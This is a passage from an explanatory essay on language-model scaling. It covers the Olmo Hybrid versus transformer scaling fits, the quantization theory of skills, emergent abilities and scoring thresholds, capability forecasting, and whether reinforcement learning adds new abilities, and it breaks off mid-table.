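That saving assumes the other constants are equal, but the same fit gives the transformer a slightly lower floor E (1.569 against 1.597), which cancels the hybrid's advantage in a large run. At 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.21 for both architectures. The actual losses were 2.17 for Olmo 3 and 2.14 for the hybrid. The difference in E is within the margin of error and may not be real, so we can't use the fit to determine which architecture has the lower loss at that size.

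The fit with free exponents predicted the two large models better, at 2.16 and 2.14, but it is too uncertain to establish a difference between the architectures. For a compute budget of 10²² FLOP, it projects a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the interval for the difference includes zero, running from 0.14 in the hybrid's favor to 0.06 in the transformer's. At 10²⁰ FLOP, well inside the tested range, the interval excludes zero. The projected saving in tokens grows from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion, but the interval excludes the possibility of no saving at only one of the six sizes listed, 3 billion.

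The hybrid almost certainly learns more from the same data in small runs, and it did so in one large run. Beyond those runs, the size of its advantage is a guess. At equal compute, a purely recurrent version had a slightly lower loss than the transformer over most of the tested range, unlike the LSTMs, which fell steadily behind.

### How separate skills could add up to a smooth curve

It isn't obvious why the ability to follow a shell game should help a model answer questions about law or biology. The explanation in *Olmo Hybrid* builds on a theory of where scaling laws come from. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it. Each token depends on one skill, and the k-th most common skill is needed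 for a share of tokens

p_k = c / k^(α+1)

where c makes the shares add up to 1. With α = 0.5, the most common skill accounts for 38 percent of tokens, the hundredth for about one token in 2,600, and the thousandth for about one in 83,000.

Suppose that training must see a skill τ times to learn it. If τ is 1,000, the hundredth skill takes 2.6 million tokens and the thousandth takes 83 million. With D tokens, the last skill learned, number n, is the one that has appeared just often enough, so D · p_n = τ. Solving for n gives

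n ∝ D^(1/(α+1))

Ten times the data therefore gives 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6, times as many skills.

The model still makes avoidable errors on tokens that need skills it lacks. The share of those tokens is the sum of p_k over all k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). With 4.6 times as many skills, this share, and with it the reducible loss, falls to about 46% of its previous value (4.6^(−0.5)). In general, the reducible loss is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)), a power law like the one researchers measure. The curve looks smooth because each skill affects only a tiny part of the average loss.

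If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to N, and the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−α). The theory therefore predicts that the data exponent equals α/(α+1), where α is the parameter exponent.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data that satisfy its assumptions. They mixed 500 hidden-parity tasks, each depending on 3 of 100 bits, at frequencies that followed a power law. Small networks learned each task abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that language has the structure the theory assumes.

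On real text, the evidence is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in models of 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This would fit their theory if most tokens draw on several skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the smallest model's weights. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with rank at an exponent of −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. These figures are compatible, because Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But they correspond to α values of 0.24 and 0.08, so the uncertainty is larger than the predicted α.

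The predicted relation between the exponents fits the *Olmo Hybrid* transformer fairly well. Its parameter exponent of 0.252 implies a data exponent of 0.201, and the measured value was 0.213. The fit is worse for the hybrid (0.184 predicted, 0.219 measured) and worst for the purely recurrent network (0.155 predicted, 0.227 measured). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The confidence intervals in *Olmo Hybrid* are wide, so none of this is decisive. However, *Olmo Hybrid* gets its clearest result by setting both exponents to 0.22, which is inconsistent with the theory it uses to explain that result.

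### Adding skills that a network cannot express

*Olmo Hybrid* extends the theory by supposing that an architecture is unable to express a random fraction ε of the skills. Training can still approximate such a skill, for example with a lookup table that covers the common cases, but this takes T′ examples instead of T. If the table eventually works as well as the rule would, the data coefficient is proportional to

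(1 − ε) · T^(α/(α+1)) + ε · T′^(α/(α+1))

If α is again 0.5, the exponent in this formula is 1/3. If inexpressible skills also need 1,000 times as many examples, their weight in the coefficient is the cube root of 1,000, or 10. With T = 1 and a tenth of the skills inexpressible, the coefficient is 0.90 + 0.10 × 10 = 1.9. If a better architecture reduces that fraction to 0.05, the coefficient is 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, which is 1.31 times lower. Because the reducible loss falls only with the cube root of the data, the better architecture needs 1.31³, or about 2.25, times less data to reach the same loss, even though 95 percent of the skills are as hard for it to learn as before.

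The extension also allows for two other effects in the less expressive architecture. Its floor E may be higher because a lookup table never predicts as well as the rule, or its parameter coefficient A may be higher because the table takes up more parameters. Since the fits showed no clear difference in E or A, the team favors the version in which inexpressible skills differ only in needing more examples.

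That version has two problems. A lookup table that takes 1,000 times as many examples to fill would presumably also take more weights to store. The version also can't explain why a hybrid would do better on unrelated subjects. *Olmo Hybrid* suggests that a more expressive network needs fewer parameters for the hard skills and can use the rest for other skills. But if inexpressible skills need no extra parameters, the hybrid has none to free up, and its whole gain must come from skills that the transformer cannot express. The favored version is therefore wrong unless those skills are common in exam questions.

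The measurements don't determine how many such skills there are. If the exponent is 0.22, as measured, and the hybrid can express every skill, the observed ratio between the data coefficients fits a transformer that can't express 4 percent of skills and needs 1,000 times as many examples for each. It fits equally well if the transformer can't express 20 percent of skills and needs 10 times as many examples for each.

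The assumption that inexpressible skills are spread evenly between common and rare ones is also doubtful. The theorems show only that no transformer can follow shell games of every length, and Merrill and Sabharwal's trained 24-layer networks handled about 310 rearrangements. Text that requires tracking more updates than that is probably uncommon. If so, most inexpressible skills are rare, and an architecture that can express them would gain little until it had trained on a lot of data.

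### Removing the extra expressivity

A more direct test is to remove the source of the extra expressivity and see whether the hybrid still learns more efficiently. In Gated DeltaNet, that means keeping the factor c in the memory update at or below 1, so a layer can no longer swap stored values.

The restriction made almost no difference on ordinary text. The table shows the average error on mathematics, code and question-answering tasks, in bits per byte of text.

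| Architecture | About 760 million parameters | About 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid, c up to 2 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid, c up to 1 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 layers | 0.732 | 0.698 |

The restricted hybrid kept the entire advantage over the transformer at these two sizes. It was clearly worse than the unrestricted one only at 370 million parameters. Among the purely recurrent networks, the restricted version was slightly better at six of the seven sizes. The team acknowledges that this may contradict its theory and that some other benefit of Gated DeltaNet could be responsible.

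The explanation could still hold if even the restricted layers can express useful things that a transformer can't. *Olmo Hybrid* calls this an open question. The results for Mamba-2, another recurrent design, lend the idea some support. Mamba is theoretically limited to TC0, like the transformer, and hybrids with Mamba-2 layers did worse than hybrids with Gated DeltaNet at every size. At 1 billion parameters, the Mamba-2 hybrids also did worse than the transformer.

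But the two recurrent designs differ in other ways. Gated DeltaNet can erase one outdated item from its memory before writing a new one, even when c is at most 1, while Mamba-2 mostly lets old contents fade. Selective erasure could make better use of limited memory whether or not it expands the class of problems the network can solve. The Mamba-2 hybrids also had fewer parameters, with 400 million against 523 million at the size labeled 370 million, and 1,387 million against 1,482 million at the largest size.

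This experiment is the strongest evidence against the simplest form of the expressivity explanation. If the hybrid were efficient because it can swap stored values, a version that can't swap them should have lost at least part of the gain.

### What else could explain the gain

Training stability is one possible explanation for the hybrid's advantage. The team counted a spike whenever the overall size of the gradient was at least six standard deviations from its average over the last 128 measurements. During the 7-billion-parameter runs, spikes became increasingly frequent in Olmo 3 but stayed at a low, steady rate in the hybrid. A run with fewer spikes may make better use of its data. To separate the effect of stability from that of expressivity, researchers could stabilize the transformer by other means and check whether the gap closes.

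The recurrent layers also contain parts that have little to do with state tracking. Short convolutions mix each token's information with that of the three tokens before it, and an output gate scales the layer's output. Removing the gate from the hybrid made little difference. The convolutions remain a possible cause, because the experiments on the gate and on c left them in place.

Size accounts for some of the difference in the table above. The team gave all the architectures the same number of layers and the same width, which left the hybrids with more parameters. At the largest size, the hybrid had 1,482 million parameters and the transformer had 1,279 million. By the transformer's scaling law, that many extra parameters would lower its loss by about 0.02. The fits use the exact parameter counts, so size can't explain the lower B.

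In the 7-billion-parameter hybrid, recurrent layers replaced Olmo 3's short-range attention layers, which could not attend to tokens more than 4,096 positions back. A recurrent layer can carry some information forward from the start of the text, which probably also helped the hybrid on long documents. This is an advantage over Olmo 3 more than over transformers in general.

### Other hybrid models

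Several companies have adopted hybrids, some at larger scales. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a commentary on the release, Qwen and Kimi use Gated DeltaNet, while Granite and Nemotron use Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, from 2026, uses Gated DeltaNet.

Their success shows that hybrids can compete, but it is weak evidence about expressivity. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use Gated DeltaNet without the extended range of c, so they omit the feature that the theory emphasizes. Companies also have a simpler reason to use recurrent layers, which is saving memory. At a context of 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer in a model shaped like Olmo 3 stores 512 megabytes of past keys and values, whereas the hybrid's recurrent layer stores about 1 megabyte regardless of the text's length.

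Comparisons between released models also don't isolate the architecture, because the models were trained on different data. Falcon H1, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, beat Ai2's hybrid on mathematics by 65.7 to 55.1 after training on 12 trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B, a transformer trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 67.2. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model, had about as many parameters and training tokens as Ai2's hybrid but scored 33.7 on mathematics and zero on RULER at 64,000 tokens. The RULER result is consistent with the weakness of recurrent networks at recall, though differences in data could account for much of the gap in mathematics.

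### Whether an architecture could change the exponent

In the extended theory, expressivity changes the coefficients of the scaling law and leaves the exponents alone, because these depend only on how common each skill is in the data. A rival theory puts the exponents in the architecture. Liu (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, divides the reducible loss into three parts:

L − L₀ = a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3)

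Here L₀ is the floor, m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers, τ is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, and a, b and c are constants. The width term arises because a model packs far more features into its internal vectors than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The depth term arises because most layers do similar work and reduce errors mainly by averaging. The last term comes from the softmax function at the output, whose gradients shrink as the model's predictions become more confident. None of these three terms requires the data to contain skills whose frequencies follow a power law.

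Liu fitted this form to about 200 training runs reconstructed from the Chinchilla study, leaving the exponents free. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, close to the predicted 1, 1 and 1/3. The fits in *Olmo Hybrid* agree less well with the prediction, with data exponents between 0.21 and 0.23 and all three confidence intervals below 1/3. That may be because the models were small, since Liu expects the formula to be accurate only for large models and long training.

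The two theories differ greatly in how much a better architecture could achieve. According to Liu, the reducible loss of a well-proportioned transformer falls as C^(−1/6), where C is compute, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute. Liu's most optimistic estimate is that reducible loss would fall as C^(−1/2) if layers did different work instead of averaging and the output stage first narrowed down the plausible tokens. Halving it would then take only 4 times as much compute. The hybrid's gain looks like the smaller kind, because its exponents could not be distinguished from the transformer's.

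## How lower prediction error turns into new abilities

Larger runs and better architectures both lower the loss, but people use language models for what they can do. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and any one ability affects very few of them. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a multiplication problem. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of about 2.3 on that token, and a model that can multiply has a loss near zero, so learning to multiply lowers the average loss by about 0.0000023. The *Olmo Hybrid* scaling law's prediction of the loss of a 32-billion-parameter model was off by 0.03, about 13,000 times as much. A forecast can therefore predict the loss almost exactly without showing whether the model can multiply.

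### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump only at 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

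A lack of scale can look like a failure of the architecture, as it did on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes. The GPT-3 team suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design and beat chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

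### What all-or-nothing scoring does to steady progress

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. An exact-match test gives full credit for a perfect answer and nothing for any other. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of n tokens entirely right with probability pⁿ. For 20 tokens, this gives:

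| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001 percent |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1 percent |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12 percent |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36 percent |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82 percent |

The model eliminates six of its ten errors between the first two rows, but the exact-match score barely moves. Between 0.90 and 0.99, it eliminates fewer than two more, yet the score rises by 70 percentage points. Small tests add to the effect, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

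Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped with model size, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest models had exact-match scores above chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score.

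Wei and colleagues had already noticed that a model's loss on the right answers can improve while its score stays flat. They thought this only partly explained sudden jumps in score, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because the right option must get the highest probability. A model that raises that option's probability from 10 to 24 percent still gets the question wrong if it gives another option 30 percent.

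All-or-nothing scoring can make rapid improvement look instantaneous, but it still requires fairly fast progress on individual tokens. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.90 to 0.99 means reducing the loss on those tokens from 0.105 to 0.010. If that loss shrank with the exponent of 0.22 that *Olmo Hybrid* used for data, a hundred times as much data would raise the exact-match score from 12 to only 47 percent, and reaching 82 percent would take about 44,000 times as much. A jump between one model size and the next therefore suggests that the loss on that task is falling much faster than the average loss.

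### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps, and Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported some candidates in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

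Scores on eight of the tests improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues then applied two smoother measures to MMLU and C-Eval. The first, the probability the model assigned to the correct option, also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but a model can do this without learning anything about the subject. With four options, a model that always puts 100 percent on one option and is right a quarter of the time averages 1.5. A model that puts 25 percent on every option scores 0.75 without any more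 knowledge of the subject. No model scored below 0.75 until it reached the threshold. This weakens the evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues, who had used smooth Brier curves for LaMDA to argue against sudden jumps.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenization. Du and colleagues also tried the smoother measures only on the two exams. The jump on those exams may reflect a minor skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes sudden gains on MMLU mainly to learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, so a model might know a good deal of history before it learns to reply with a letter.

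Some jumps in ability have a cause that changing the scoring method would not remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers.

### Luck in training

Most studies train a single model at each size, so they can't distinguish the effect of size from luck. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They then tested the transformers on longer problems than those in training.

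At many sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer problems and others had not, with few in between. As network size increased, the proportion of successes rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network at each size could see either a sudden jump or a fairly steady improvement, depending on the seeds. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the highest token loss in each answer.

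One-layer networks never learned the general method, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, but most runs succeeded only in larger networks. The most likely explanation is that one layer can't represent the method, while networks slightly above the minimum size can, but training only sometimes finds it. The size at which an ability usually appears may therefore be much larger than the size it requires.

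These are tiny networks trained on an artificial task. Nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a frontier model, so it is hard to say how much luck matters at that scale.

### Whether it matters if the jump is a measurement effect

A small model can score zero on a task for different reasons. If the reason is all-or-nothing scoring, a smoother measure will already show progress that researchers can extrapolate. If the ability appears only once loss falls below a threshold, smoother measures will also stay at chance level, and researchers can't predict from the small model's results when the ability will appear. If the reason is luck, retraining the same model with different seeds will occasionally succeed. Different explanations can be right for different tasks. Arithmetic in GPT-3 seems to fit the first fairly well, and the exam results of Du and colleagues fit the second.

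*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly under a finer measure. The label hardly matters to someone who needs the task done. If a model gets two of the 20 tokens in a payment instruction wrong, the money may go to the wrong account, even if an earlier model got four wrong. To this user, a model that succeeds 12 percent of the time is useless, and one that succeeds 82 percent of the time is close to usable. The difference is smaller for someone who can easily check answers, because the weaker model needs about eight attempts on average to produce a correct answer, and the stronger one needs 1.2.

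The distinction matters more to forecasters, because if a sudden jump in ability is a measurement effect, small models give advance warning of it. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post replying to Schaeffer and colleagues, argues that this warning may not always be available. It compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Measuring the height of the jumps removes the surprise. But for many real tasks, especially those that require long reasoning, nobody knows how to break the task into measurable parts before something has solved it.

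### How well researchers can forecast abilities

One approach is to predict a difficult ability from easier ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 published models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in these scores, and a single number, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for nearly 80 percent. Within each family, this number rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, although some families used compute more efficiently than others.

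Using only the weaker models, they then fitted S-shaped curves relating these numbers to performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the stronger models, the typical error was 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 for forecasts based on compute alone. In May 2024 they also published forecasts for models that did not yet exist. By September, these had held up well against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

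This method needs the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, or a good estimate of them, so it is better at showing which abilities go together than at predicting what a planned training run will produce. It also needs at least a few models that do slightly better than chance on the task, so it can't predict an ability that no existing model has begun to show.

Another approach predicts test scores directly from the pretraining loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated widely or followed no trend.

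The details of the experiment also mattered. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training collections looked better. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different prompts and numbers of answer choices. Another test seemed to have no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. So the 39 percent partly reflects how well researchers currently run these tests, and better methods might raise it.

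Recent work has improved the forecasts without removing this problem. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to extend the curves instead of looking for one formula that fits every task. Its average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for the usual S-shaped formula, and it also worked on unfamiliar tasks and model families. But a low average could still include large errors on a few of the tasks where accuracy jumps.

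*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead forecasts how well the best models at a given level of compute can do. It notes that models trained with similar compute vary widely in ability because their training after pretraining differs. Its approach may suit someone who wants to know what is attainable, but it doesn't predict what a particular model will achieve.

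Poor settings in small models may also hide trends. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many combinations of settings. With only four combinations at each size, they could not see a scaling law for the loss, but with 256 they obtained an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million, so small experiments need the most careful tuning.

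They also rely on a regularity much like the one Du and colleagues found, in which models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. The loss then determines what a model can do, but researchers may have to train a model to that loss to find out which abilities it has.

### Abilities that are rare in the data

The link between loss and mathematical ability weakens as models improve, because web text contains so little advanced mathematics. Early reductions in loss reflect better grammar and more general knowledge, which help with mathematics as well as everyday topics, but later reductions probably improve mathematical ability less and less.

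The main obstacle to learning a new ability is that examples of it are rare in the training data, not that people find it difficult. A good model can often predict mathematical text more easily than a blog, because a proof follows from what came before, while a blogger may change the subject unpredictably. Suppose a network needs 100,000 examples of a certain kind of proof, and one web page in ten million contains one. The network would have to read a trillion pages. If engineers find or write enough examples to raise the share to one page in 10,000, it would need to read only a billion.

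If the share is tiny, then, the ability may exist only at a scale that nobody can afford. If the share is zero, more of the same data adds no examples. A model may still be able to gain the ability by combining others. Wei and colleagues point out that pretraining did not explicitly include the tasks on which they saw jumps. But the model has to learn those component abilities from its data, so the first condition also requires the data to adequately cover the ability or its components.

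Zhao and colleagues measured how changing the data can substitute for scale. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They used 80 different seeds for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 percent, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing. When the share was above 20 percent, every run scored around 25 percent or higher. The larger model did so consistently with a 10 percent share. So doubling the share of MMLU questions had much the same effect on the smaller model as tripling its size.

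The ability was modest. Models that scored near zero were failing to give valid answers, so most of the gain came from learning the format, although some models also recovered part of their earlier knowledge. They were also relearning the task, since the original models could already do it. Released models offer a larger but less controlled example. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, which they attribute to more training text and better filtering.

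### What prediction alone can't supply

Even a perfect predictor of web text would not always give the best answer it could. If someone types "The cause of Alzheimer's disease is", a model trained only on web text should continue with the theories that people currently propose, even if its weights contain enough facts to work out the true cause, because the true cause is not what usually follows those words. Presenting the prompt as an excerpt from a textbook published in 2050 is of limited help, since web pages with such dates are mostly fiction. Training on example questions and answers makes the model predict the replies of whoever wrote the examples, but it doesn't make the model's answers any more correct than those examples.

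Lowering a model's loss improves its answers only up to a point. A weak model lowers its loss and gives better answers by learning common facts, but a very strong one can lower its loss further by learning exactly which mistakes people make and when, without its answers getting better.

The usual explanation is that text is evidence about the world and about the minds that produced it. To predict a chemist's notes well, a model may have to approximate how the chemist reasons, and it can then combine this with what it has learned from thousands of other experts. An experiment cited by Rushing and Gomez-Lavin provides some evidence for the first step. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose its moves.

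However, Othello has simple, exact rules and plentiful game records. Many accounts of human psychology could fit the same web pages, and a model that only reads can't run an experiment to decide between them. Pretraining on the work of human experts could plausibly produce a model that reasons like them, but it is much less clear that it would produce one that reasons far better. This objection applies more to the data than to prediction, because the same objective would teach better reasoning if the text contained enough of it.

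### Making the strong hypothesis testable

These forecasts partly answer Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection that no result could refute the strong scaling hypothesis if its proponents predict only that larger models will do something surprising, without saying which abilities will appear and when. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin contrast the hypothesis with cognitive science, where researchers also describe abilities as emergent. Those researchers start with abilities that people are known to have and propose mechanisms for them, which experiments can show to be wrong.

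Wei and colleagues call tasks that models cannot yet do prime candidates for future emergence, and mention dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models did no better than chance. But they don't say at what scale models should become able to do these tasks, so if the next model fails at all of them, a proponent can still say that a later one will succeed.

The forecasts that Ruan and colleagues published in advance were testable, because they gave curves for named tasks that new models could have contradicted. The claim about the loss threshold is also testable, and it would be false if a model trained on the same text did well on MMLU with a loss of 2.4. However, these successes support particular forecasts, not the general idea that larger runs will keep producing new abilities. Du and colleagues say that further thresholds may not exist at larger scales.

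Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions before an experiment and use several kinds of measure. A forecast about scaling should also specify the data mixture. Otherwise a company could make the forecast come true by adding thousands of examples of the task, which would show that the added data helped but reveal little about the effect of scale.

Better forecasts don't settle Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's doubts about tests of cognitive ability in machines. Commentators have reported IQs of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3. But IQ tests are informative about people because people's scores on different tests rise and fall together in a known pattern, and they cite an analysis that did not find this pattern in language models. A single number explains nearly 80 percent of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' benchmarks, which suggests that models' abilities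 tend to rise together. But models trained with more compute usually have more parameters and more training text, so their scores could rise together even if the abilities behind them had little in common.

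## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the pretrained model lacked

Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check often greatly improves a pretrained model's scores in mathematics and programming. If it produces new abilities, then scaling up reinforcement learning is a second way to get them, besides scaling up pretraining. But if it only makes the model use what it has already learned more reliably, pretraining still limits which abilities the model can have.

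Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "new" ability. Suppose a model can add, and multiplies correctly half the time. After reinforcement learning, it may multiply correctly every time, which is a more reliable old skill. It may start multiplying and then adding to total a bill, which is a new combination of old skills. Or it may learn to take square roots, which is a new skill if it had no method for them before. A higher test score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

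### Learning from a group of answers

GRPO, the method behind most of the results below, compares several answers to the same problem. With a reward r_i of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each answer gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / spread of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success strongly.

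If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, which is why ScaleRL leaves such groups out. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model then learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 contains at least one success 1.6 percent of the time, and with a rate of 1 in a million, 0.0016 percent of the time. With 48 such problems per training step, the first rate gives a success in about half of all steps, and the second gives one about every 1,300 steps.

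*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal result that methods of this kind can make no progress if the base model never produces a right answer. However, a language model normally gives every token some probability, so its chance of success is rarely exactly zero. Training on other problems may also raise that chance. The practical difficulty is raising it from one in a million to something like one in a thousand.

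### Base models that overtake their trained versions

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1 in 1,000, pass@1 is 0.1 percent and pass@1,024 is 64 percent. Researchers average this over all the problems in a test, and the average can favor different models at different values of k. Here is an invented test with two problems:

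| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 20 percent | 90 percent |
| Success rate on problem B | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Average pass@1 | 10.5 percent | 45 percent |
| Average pass@256 | 96 percent | 51 percent |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and for problems with pictures.

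Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, however, beat its base model at every k, so the test can detect when training widens that range.

At large k, a model may solve problems by lucky guessing. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve about 64 percent of the problems in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems. Programs that must pass a series of tests are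 also very hard to guess. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the overall result, although the AIME sample is tiny.

Their other evidence is weaker. For two AIME problems, they measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, and found them as predictable as the base model's own most likely solutions. But this measure averages over all the tokens in a solution. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea that the base model would produce once in 10,000 attempts, the idea's rarity changes the measure by less than 1 percent.

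### How a score can rise from zero without a new skill

A base model's failure at large k is also hard to interpret. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right a quarter of the time. It gets all ten right about once in a million attempts, so its pass@1,024 is about 0.1 percent. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the model solves the ten-step problem 60 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works much like this, improving sub-tasks the model can already solve until long chains of them succeed. The paper counts the result as a new capability. It is one for someone who needs the ten-step problem solved, although training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

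To show that reinforcement learning has given a model an ability it lacked, researchers have to control what the model knew beforehand and look at how it solves the problems.

### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that transform a string, such as removing its vowels. The functions had meaningless names like func_16, so the model could not know from pretraining what they did. In a second stage, they trained the model with either reinforcement learning or rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the model's correct answers and trains it to imitate them. The test combined functions that the model had not practiced in that stage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

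| Second stage of training | Two functions in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
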